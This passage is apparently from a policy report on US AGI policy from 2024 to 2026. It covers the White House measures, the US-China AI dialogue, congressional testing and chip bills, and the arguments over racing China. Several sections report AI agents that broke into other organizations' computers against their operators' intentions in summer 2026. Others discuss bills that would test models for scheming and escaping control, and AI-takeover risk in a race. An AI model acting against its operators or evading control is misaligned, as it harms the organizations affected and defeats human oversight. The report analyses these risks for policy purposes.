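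VOA found that the agreement also does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese government's version, Xi said the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That aim is broader than Bessent's because it would also cover loss of control outside the military, but the Chinese version describes what Xi proposed, not what Trump accepted.

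On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to WGCU's NPR report, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence. The two positions may be compatible, since a president can reject international rules and still make a deal with one rival. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

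The dialogue is a cautious policy, but so far it has not slowed anyone's AI development. The incident channel could be its most useful part. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might keep China from treating it as an attack. Both sides could use such a channel and still compete, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline during the nuclear arms race. Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

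### What prompted the measures

| Measure | Classification | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews under the June order | Caution | Mythos and its hacking ability |
| Accord with companies | Caution | The summer's incidents and public pressure |
| Renaming order | Neither | Trump's preference |
| Super Intelligence Force | Mainly racing, with a review of incidents | Incidents, public pressure and competition with China |
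| Dialogue and incident channel | Caution | Incidents, cyberattacks and better relations with Xi |
| Human involvement in military AI | Caution in use, not development | Unclear |

The June order's cause is the easiest to identify, and it appears to be Mythos. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, helped lead the response to Mythos in the spring and then carried out the order, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The order's design also fits this explanation, because the government tests only for hacking. If officials had mainly feared AGI, they would probably have asked for tests of deception and resistance to correction as well. The summer's incidents can't have caused the order, since nobody outside the companies knew about them when Trump signed it.

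Those incidents probably influenced the measures of September and October. A channel for AI incidents and a review of how companies report them are logical responses to the Hugging Face attack. But the accord came while Cybernews was describing AI safety as a major public issue, with researchers warning that AI could kill people within a decade and lawmakers of both parties calling for action. This makes it hard to separate the influence of the incidents from that of the alarm they caused.

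Belief in AGI may have had an indirect effect through those researchers. They expected very powerful AI soon and alarmed voters and members of Congress, whom the White House could not dismiss as easily as "doomers" and had to answer. Trump himself gives little sign of the belief. He came closest at the press conference on 20 November, when he said the problem with super intelligence is that "it may be too super". In Shenzhen he had called it "almost completely good".

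Other prominent supporters of racing had become more worried by then. Alexandr Wang, who had once told Trump that America must win the AI war, was now Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November he published an essay warning that humanity would struggle to keep control of a far more capable superintelligence, VOA reported. The essay can't have influenced the Shenzhen agreement, which came first.

Voters had their own reasons to want more caution. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The poll is weak evidence of fear of AGI, because candidates had campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).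 The election also came too late to explain the accord or the start of the dialogue, though it may have made Trump readier to talk about guardrails two weeks later.

In November a series of outages hit banks, air traffic control, Microsoft and the NSA. The Wall Street Journal attributed several of them to patches for flaws that AI had found. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information that the failures were related to each other or to a malign actor, according to Associated Press' *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans* (2026). If the Journal was right, AI's hacking ability caused harm without any attack, because companies were rushing to install fixes. The clearinghouse in the June order was supposed to coordinate such fixes. The White House replaced Cairncross on 19 November.

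## Congress: bills on winning the competition and bills on AGI risk

Every safety measure the Trump administration arranged with AI companies in 2026 was voluntary, but Congress can pass rules with penalties. Since 2024 some members have tried to make developers test their most powerful models before releasing them. Others wanted to spend more on American AI or keep chips from China. By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the testing bills, and the competition bills had done only somewhat better.

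### Bills that would make developers test their models

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for regulating future frontier models. It addressed the risk that AI might make biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks easier. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, the government would oversee the hardware, development and deployment of such models. A developer would have to notify the government before training a model, guard it against theft and get a license before releasing it.

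All four dangers are forms of misuse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that people may be unable to control advanced AI, praised the senators but asked them to cover loss of control too. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) pointed out that AI could cause a catastrophe even if the people using it meant well.

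The senators did not take this advice when they turned the framework into a bill that December, with Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, under an official whom the Senate had to confirm. A developer would have had to:

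- report to the office on its covered models
- evaluate them for extreme risks with what FedScoop called a "take-home test", which the office would design
- meet cybersecurity standards
- go through a government review before deployment

The bill would also have prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Neither Biden's order nor Trump's gave the government that power. But the bill defined a covered model as "accessible to users in the United States", so a company might have argued that the law didn't apply to a model it used only internally. The bill's review, like the reviews in Trump's June 2026 order, would probably have come too late to prevent that summer's break-ins.

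In September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which dealt directly with loss of control. It would have the Energy Department test models above the same computing threshold for signs that they might escape human control or engage in "scheming" (deceiving people about their abilities or goals). Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Those that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

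That minimum fine would come to $365 million a year, less than 4% of OpenAI's revenue at its mid-2025 rate. The bill also didn't require models to pass the tests. Instead, the department would have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including options for dealing with superintelligence, and would have to consider nationalization among other possibilities.

This bill is the best evidence from Congress that belief in near-term AGI can make lawmakers cautious. Fear of terrorists or hackers doesn't explain why a senator would want tests for scheming or a plan for superintelligence. Hawley had other reasons to restrain AI companies, since he had criticized big technology firms for years. He was also a China hawk who had introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut American AI off from China. He evidently saw no conflict between slowing American developers and competing with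 Chinese ones.

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed a bill to forbid federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It would have imposed no requirements on AI developers. Congress didn't pass it, but the defense act for fiscal 2025 included a milder statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The Pentagon already had a policy of keeping people involved, so the statement required little change. People have worried since the Cold War that computers could start a nuclear war, and that worry doesn't depend on AGI.

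### A safety bill with "dominance" in its title

In April 2024 Romney's group called its proposal a framework to mitigate extreme risks. By December the proposal had become a bill on "Preserving American Dominance". In between, Trump had won the presidential election, and Republicans were about to take over the Senate. The sponsors still used the old language to publicize the bill, and the press release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office was headlined *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

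The sponsors probably chose the title to preempt the objection that safety tests would let China take the lead, which opponents of California's SB 1047 had raised that year. A title about American dominance would also make it easier for a Republican senator to vote for an AI Safety Review Office.

The election can't be the whole explanation. In April the senators had already promised to help American industry "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries", and they repeated those words in the bill. Moran spoke of a "competitive edge", while King wanted the country to move "carefully, warily, and thoughtfully". Some of them may have cared about both competition and caution. The bill's definition of a covered model would have included Chinese models that Americans could use, so on paper the law would not have put American companies at a disadvantage at home.

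Justifying a safety rule as a way to preserve American dominance lets opponents ask whether a three-month delay for testing helps or harms that goal, and sometimes it will plainly harm it. The delay is easier to defend when the rule is presented as protection against a disaster. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* records no action after the bill's introduction, but this is weak evidence against the dominance argument, because the Congress ended two weeks later and Romney retired.

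The Dominance Act has the clearest mismatch between title and contents. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members of both parties started in November 2026, takes a milder version of the same approach. Lau and colleagues report that its members want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

### Plans to spend more and reach AGI first

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer led the main effort to write a broad AI agenda for Congress. He worked with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and in 2023 they held nine forums for executives, researchers and critics of the industry. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defense spending on AI. They took the figure from the commission Eric Schmidt had chaired.

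The roadmap contained much less about rules. Schumer's group asked Senate committees to consider when a model should be tested before release, define AGI better, assess how likely it was and how dangerous it might be, and develop a policy for it. The group left the details to the committees, so the roadmap required nothing of developers, and Congress didn't provide the $32 billion either.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further in November 2024, when it proposed its "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI. It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive field. The commission wanted Congress to authorize and fund multi-year government contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill orders for those projects before others.

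Belief in AGI clearly shaped this recommendation, and the commission attached no safety conditions to it. However, Congress had created the commission to study the risks of America's relationship with China, so its members had reason to see most technologies as competitions with China. Their report also contained little evidence that the Chinese government was running a comparable AGI program.

Congress did not create the program. A member who shared the commission's hopes could still have thought public funding unnecessary, because private investors were already paying for much of what the commission wanted, as the Stargate announcement showed two months later.

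### The vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. The clause was a racing measure, since it would have removed state limits on American developers without adding federal ones.

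The Senate removed the clause on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That vote exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz had been negotiating a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, and voted for removal only after she withdrew her support. Still, the clause failed despite support from the White House and much of the industry, and despite the argument about China.

Most of the opposition came from people who weren't thinking about AGI. Governors and state attorneys general defended their powers, parents' groups wanted to protect children, and musicians in Blackburn's state, Tennessee, wanted to keep a law against AI imitations of their voices. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican critic in the House, came closer to the subject when she said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, so it was dangerous to tie the states' hands. Someone can hold that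 view without expecting AGI, but fast progress makes it more persuasive.

The vote may have done more for caution than anything Congress enacted in this period. Under the moratorium, California probably couldn't have enforced its 2026 rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state laws through the defense act but failed. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

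### What the 2026 defense act did about AGI

The annual defense act is one of the few large bills that Congress passes every year, so members try to attach other measures to it. Rounds's plan for a Pentagon committee on AGI became section 1535 of the act for fiscal 2026.

The committee has to report to Congress by the end of January 2027, and it can't require developers to do anything. Rounds had helped write the roadmap that asked congressional committees to define AGI, but the final act doesn't define it, so the Pentagon can decide for itself what counts as AGI.

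The same act contained a competition measure with more force, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which restricts American investment in certain Chinese technology companies. Biden had begun such restrictions by executive order, and Congress put them into law. According to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), they already covered AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, and the act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems. Congress authorized $150 million to carry out the rules, 15 times CAISI's annual budget.

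### The chip bills

The GAIN AI Act was the chip bill that came closest to passing in 2025. It would have made companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren sponsored it in the Senate, which included it in its version of the defense authorization act in October 2025.

Nvidia said the bill addressed a shortage that didn't exist, and the White House lobbied against it. Microsoft, Amazon and some of Nvidia's other large American customers supported it. They had a commercial reason to, because they stood to get chips sooner, but the bill also appealed to people who wanted to keep China from reaching AGI first.

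Congress left GAIN AI out of the final act after Huang met Trump, according to The Business Times. But the January 2026 rule on H200 sales kept a weaker version of the bill's main idea by protecting American customers' orders from delay.

The Nvidia scandal of November 2026 revived the effort. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" in favor of limits, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, and lawmakers promoted four bills:

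- *The AI Overwatch Act* would let Congress block licenses for advanced chips, much as it can object to arms sales.
- *The Chip Security Act* would make companies track where their advanced chips are.
- *The Match Act* would put pressure on allies to stop selling China chipmaking tools and servicing the ones it has.
- *The Remote Access Security Act* would give the Commerce Department authority over Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

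The first of these might change little if Congress copied the procedure for arms sales exactly, because a president can veto a resolution against a sale and Congress has never blocked one that way. This may be why the bill's supporters wanted something stronger by November. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

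The Remote Access Security Act might also matter less than it did when the House passed it in January 2026, because the Commerce Department has since issued its own rule. But a law would settle the doubts about the department's authority. The Match Act would use pressure, whereas the Biden administration relied mainly on long negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands.

None of the four bills would restrict what an American lab can train. In November, their supporters talked about smuggling, spying and China's military, so the scandal explains the timing better than any change in beliefs about AGI.

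### The defense act for 2027

The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense act in July 2026 by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a program in the bill for tracking and fixing AI incidents in the Pentagon. The bill would also set up a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Like Trump's June memorandum, the bill combines faster adoption with some caution in the military's own use of AI.

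Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version of the NDAA in July because of the war with Iran and the bill's total cost, which delayed all of its AI provisions for reasons unrelated to AI. In early December negotiators were still working on the final text. Party leaders were reportedly considering combining it with a government funding bill (Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*).

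The chip bills had good prospects by then. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding restrictions to the act, and the Senate's Republican leader said new limits were very likely. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety advocacy group, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

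Trump remained an obstacle because he had stood by Huang throughout the scandal. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign the defense act anyway, since he wanted more military spending and money for the war. That is likely but not certain, because Trump vetoed an earlier defense act in December 2020 and Congress had to override him.

### Which kind of bill passed more often

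On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure. The Senate had passed it 62 to 33, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). The law shortens the time for environmental lawsuits and limits who can sue. It also requires new data centers to plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that Trump presented the law as a way to compete with China and that the White House expected it to lead to more data centers, though Trump didn't mention them in his speech.

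| Bill or provision | Main sponsors | AGI in its stated aims? | Purpose | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act | Markey, Lieu, Beyer, Buck | No | Caution in military use | Not passed; milder policy statement in the 2025 defense act |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | No | Caution: review models for misuse | Died without a vote |
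| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Yes, superintelligence | Caution: test for loss of control | Not passed |
| Pentagon committee on AGI | Rounds | Yes | Planning, for both aims | Law, December 2025 |
| Moratorium on state AI laws | Cruz, House Republicans | No | Racing: remove limits | Senate removed it, July 2025 |
| Outbound investment act | John Cornyn, Catherine Cortez Masto | No | Racing: limit investment in China | Law, December 2025 |
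| GAIN AI Act | Banks, Warren | No | Racing: American chip buyers first | Left out of the 2026 defense act |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton, Bill Huizenga | No | Racing: stop smuggling | Pending |
| AI Overwatch Act | Brian Mast, Banks, Warren | No | Racing: limit chip sales | Pending |
| Match Act | Members of both chambers | No | Racing: limit chipmaking tools | Pending |
| Remote Access Security Act | Mike Lawler | No | Racing: limit chip rental | Passed the House; pending |
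| Energy permitting act | Shelley Moore Capito, Heinrich, Sheldon Whitehouse | No | Mainly energy and jobs; also racing | Law, December 2026 |

Congress passed few bills on either winning the competition or AGI risk. It enacts only a few percent of the bills introduced, so a bill's failure is weak evidence of how seriously lawmakers took AGI or China. The competition measures have the better record. Two of those in the table became law, and both change what private companies can do, while the cautious provisions that Congress enacted apply only to the government.

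The difference probably has a lot to do with who objected. By the end of 2025 the outbound investment rules had few powerful American opponents, and the Treasury was already enforcing an earlier version. Nvidia, a very powerful opponent of the chip bills, kept winning until the scandal. A bill that let the government stop the release of a frontier model would have faced opposition from most of the AI industry and the White House.

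In the two proposals that drew the strongest conclusions from AGI, the commission wanted to race to build it, while Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the government to be able to keep untested models off the market. Congress adopted neither, and the only AGI measure it passed set up a committee to plan. That would make sense if most members who took AGI seriously thought it possible rather than likely, but it could also have happened if they were convinced AGI was coming and could not agree on what to do.

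### The Democratic majorities from January 2027

Bills that this Congress hasn't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The Business Times argued that this gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the chip rules on their own terms before they lost control.

The Democrats may start with the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. Trahan was reworking the bill in November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one and would expand safety incident reporting. It would also make companies disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. This requirement would do more than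 most others to help the government judge how close AGI might be.

It isn't clear how Congress will organize its work on AI. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel because they wanted to keep the subject for their own committees. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as their leader on 1 December, hadn't said whether he supported a joint committee. Any safety law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. The Democrats would be four votes short, so they would need Republicans such as Hawley.

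## Why belief in near AGI was tied to competition with China

An official who expects AGI soon may worry mainly that China will get it, or mainly that nobody will be able to control it. Between 2021 and 2026, the worry about China led to a greater number of binding rules than the worry about control. Some people defend this emphasis on China as good strategy or as a way to buy time for safety. Others attribute it to the limits of what security agencies can do, or to companies that wanted to avoid regulation. Some critics doubt that the government was consistently racing, and officials who distrusted China might have done much the same even if they hadn't expected AGI soon.

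### The decisive-advantage argument

In 2014 Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for "complete world domination". If the first country to control AGI gains such an advantage, rushing looks better than delay despite the risk of an accident, because a country that falls behind may lose its independence for good.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four premises behind this argument:

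- Someone can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not gains a decisive advantage.
- A country's security depends heavily on who gets that advantage.
- A rival is racing to AGI, or probably will.

The premise about a decisive advantage usually depends on AI that does AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) explains that each generation of such systems would build the next one faster, so even a small lead would keep growing. The leader could then develop drone swarms, cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, or missile defenses good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

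The argument also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. According to Amadori and colleagues, this assumption separates people who expect one country to dominate the world from people who expect human extinction. Both groups think superintelligence may come soon and will be enormously powerful. To favor racing, then, an official must not only believe in near-term AGI but also be fairly optimistic about control, or not have thought much about it.

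Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. They give each outcome an illustrative score for how well it serves a country, and then revise two of the scores. Only the order of the scores matters, not their size:

| | Neither country races | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
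| After their objections | 3 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

With the original scores, a country does better by racing, no matter what its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and end up worse off than if neither had.

They lower the score for a race between the two countries because it would increase several risks, including an AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls AGI, and a preventive war. Making AI do what its operators intend would directly reduce only the risk of a takeover, and racing would leave less time to work out how to do that. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Safety tests are also of little use to a country that can't risk stopping when a model fails them.

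Racing alone scores lower because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually, a country slightly behind could still defend itself. It could also steal the leader's model weights or sabotage its data centers. New weapons still have to be manufactured, and AI may not speed up manufacturing as quickly as research. An intelligence explosion could produce a large lead, but would also make it more likely that no human controls the result.

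These objections weaken the argument but don't quite defeat it. With the revised scores, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Racing never does worse than holding back, so a country unsure what its rival will do would still have a reason to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country can influence whether its rival races. Racing gives the rival a reason to race too, while a country that holds back can try agreements, inspections and deterrence. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless of what it did. They also note that their scores do not reflect how much worse human extinction may be than a rival's victory.

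*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) names three dangers for the United States: it could lose the race, provoke a war, or, along with everyone else, lose control of AI. Two of the three authors also wrote the 2025 paper, so the two papers are not independent.

They argue that countries can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. They also see reasons to doubt that either country would attack early. Officials will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and a nuclear-armed rival is a dangerous target. But officials who dismiss superintelligence will also do little about the risk of losing control of it.

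The decisive-advantage argument clearly influenced the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Its influence on the Biden White House is harder to establish. In mid-2025 Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted the United States to "win that race" to AGI and would rather not give China chips "so that they can get there first", but he did not say that the winner would dominate the world.

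Sacks shows that officials can favor racing without this argument. Documents from 2021 or 2022 showing that officials chose the same chip limits for purely military reasons would count more strongly against it. So would evidence that officials who thought AGI was distant generally supported the controls as firmly as those who thought it was near.

### The lead-as-buffer argument

Concern about losing control of AI can also justify chip controls, on the argument that a lead over China would give the United States room to slow down. Aschenbrenner, for example, wanted a lead that the United States could partly "cash in" for safety work.

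Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China not to attack before the United States reaches superintelligence. It also requires the US government to care about making superintelligence safe, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for that. An American monopoly might also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

The American lead may also be too short to allow a pause. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But a small gap in test scores can exist alongside a larger one in harder work or in computing power, so we can't tell from these figures how many months a country could pause without falling behind.

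Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a lead "buys us time" and is worth nothing if wasted, but he was thinking mainly of military and intelligence work. In the same interview, he divided the competition with China into building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them for national security. He did not list safety as a separate part, although he had told Klein that he wanted to use the lead for it. A lead of a few months is hard to use for both faster military adoption and slower, safer development.

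None of the major federal policies from 2022 to 2026 reserved that time for safety. Three came closest:

- Biden's 2024 memorandum sought tests before release, but companies could decline.
- His offer of federal land would have required an agreement on tests, but Trump withdrew it before any company had signed a lease.
- Trump's June 2026 order allows the government up to 30 days with a new model, if the developer agrees.

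None of these policies tied the length of a delay to the size of the American lead or let the government extend a delay after a bad result.

AI companies used some time for safety in the summer of 2026, when they voluntarily paused training after their agents had broken into other organizations' computers. A supporter of the chip controls could reasonably say that the companies were able to pause because Chinese developers lacked chips.

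Supporters could also say that Aschenbrenner meant the lead to be used during the intelligence explosion, which hasn't come yet. But a government that planned to pause later would need the legal power to order a pause and some way to decide when. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration sought that power. A secret plan for a pause would be good evidence that officials took the buffer argument seriously. It would be good evidence against this if they learned that a model was dangerous, knew that China was far behind and still didn't ask for a delay.

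A leading country can also share its safety research without slowing down. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Neither side wanted the other to lose control of its weapons, and the same should be true of superintelligence. Bessent's hope that the United States and China would share ways of testing models is a small step in this direction.

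### What security agencies can do

Security agencies have far more ways to deal with a foreign rival than to control how an American company trains a model. They can spy on the rival, refuse export licenses and buy better weapons. Officials worried about AGI may therefore have acted against China because they had more power to act there. Biden's team could restrict chip exports under existing law, but requiring every frontier lab to pass safety tests would probably have taken an act of Congress.

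Sullivan's account suggests that officials also lacked the knowledge to answer existential questions about AI. After Sullivan called these questions "too imponderable", the host of The Cognitive Revolution suggested that Sullivan took them less seriously than the host did. Sullivan disagreed, but said he felt "less equipped" to answer them than to answer questions about cyberattacks or lost jobs.

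Sullivan could cite concrete evidence of the threat from China. He mentioned its very large military buildup and the malware it had placed in American infrastructure, which threatened water systems, electricity and pipelines. By contrast, an official in 2025 could cite only experiments and arguments about AI takeover. Sullivan also expected Congress to act mainly after real harm, as it did after the September 11 attacks.

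The incidents of summer 2026 partly test this explanation, because they gave officials concrete cases of AI agents acting against their operators' intentions. If a lack of such cases had been the main obstacle to binding rules for developers, those rules should then have become much more likely. The White House responded within months, but with a voluntary accord and talks with China. The test isn't conclusive, because a different administration was in office and laws take time to pass.

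The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is stronger evidence against the claim that agencies lacked tools, because it showed that officials can put heavy pressure on an American developer. But refusing to buy from a company is easier than stopping it from training a model, and a court blocked much of what the government tried to do.

Officials also chose which powers to seek. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden did not ask agencies whether they needed powers to require tests, and in his 2026 order, Trump ruled out mandatory licensing. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the administration had probably hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to strengthen the government's ability to make and carry out AI policy. With that capacity, it could at least have drafted a testing bill. If future officials get clear legal authority over frontier labs and don't use it, the institutional explanation will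 look much weaker.

### Companies that benefit from a race

The AI Now Institute thinks AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will solve climate change and cure diseases, almost anything done to build it can seem justified, and the claim is hard to check because nobody knows what AGI will look like. The institute argues that this keeps investors' money flowing and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harm AI already causes. It adds that warnings of extinction have much the same effect as the promises, because they also portray AI as all-powerful and make it seem urgent to keep it from China. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) similarly argues that promises about a distant, vague future can attract money for years without anyone being able to verify them.

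The institute also doubts that AGI is near. It cites an early 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the survey is weak evidence about what officials should have believed in late 2026.

Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which countries give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This would make sense only if speed produced a lasting lead, rules slowed innovation substantially, and the lead made the country safer. He rejects all three claims. He thinks the idea persists because companies want to avoid oversight and politicians like simple stories.

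The companies' statements fit his account. In advice to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote of a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

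An argument that benefits a company can still be true, and officials can believe it for their own reasons. Companies' interests explain the lack of binding rules for American labs quite well, but they explain the chip controls poorly, since Nvidia had the most to lose. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the policy "stuck" despite lobbying from Nvidia and others. He has reason to praise the controls because he helped create them and now does some advising for Anthropic, which supports them. But Nvidia did fail to stop them in 2022 and 2023. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote against blocking state AI laws also went against what much of the industry wanted.

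Almost every policy helps some company, so explaining each decision by saying that a different company won would fit any outcome. A more useful test is how officials respond when the companies supposedly blocking a rule start to support it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for tighter rules at the end of November 2026. If officials keep refusing after most of the large developers agree, the companies' wish to avoid regulation can't be the main reason.

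### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

People who argue for racing assume that China is racing too, or soon will be. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the researcher who called the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment supports the story.

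There is a fair amount of evidence on his side:

- Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, which a country trying to reach AGI first would probably keep secret.
- Researchers still move between countries and leading labs.
- China's 2017 plan was to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is not the same as building AGI.
- Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, although a government in a hurry to build AGI would probably want all the good chips it could get.

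A writer in The Cairo Review says that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. He attended a closed meeting in Paris in February 2025 where China presented its own network of AI safety organizations.

Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that the head of Alibaba had made AGI the company's main objective. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu among the companies it says work with the Chinese military, which contradicts the claim in The Cairo Review. Smuggling and the copying of American models show that Chinese companies are trying hard to catch up, though they could be doing so to build better chatbots rather than superintelligence.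 A secret government program might also leave few public traces.

The evidence that Chinese companies want to build AGI is therefore stronger than the evidence that the Chinese government has a program to build it. The United States is similar, in that its labs openly aim at AGI but its government has put little money directly into training frontier models. If OpenAI's pursuit of AGI is evidence that the United States is racing, then Alibaba's is probably evidence that China is too. Most of this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and China's aims may have changed since then.

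Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, his finding is better evidence of whether American policy was wise than of why officials adopted it, since people often act on mistaken beliefs. It would support the interest explanation only if officials or companies had known there was no such program and kept warning of one.

Large state funding for a few labs with the stated goal of AGI would count against his view, as would an end to published weights or travel bans on leading researchers. But such changes might also be a reaction to American controls, and hawks and their critics would then disagree about whether the hawks had predicted the changes or caused them. Evidence that China planned the changes before the October 2022 chip controls would favor the hawks, while plans that cite the controls as a reason would favor the critics.

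### Doubts about a race policy and about AGI's role

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States consistently raced, because it repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing the H200 sales. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's strict definition, a country is racing to AGI if its AI policy aims mainly at getting AGI before anyone else, so it avoids slowing its own labs and tries to slow its rivals. Trump mostly left American labs alone but allowed chip sales to China. Biden restricted China's access to chips, but he also required American labs to report large training runs and sought to test their models. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution he saw a "dissonance" between the AI Action Plan's goal of denying China computing power and the decision to sell it the H20.

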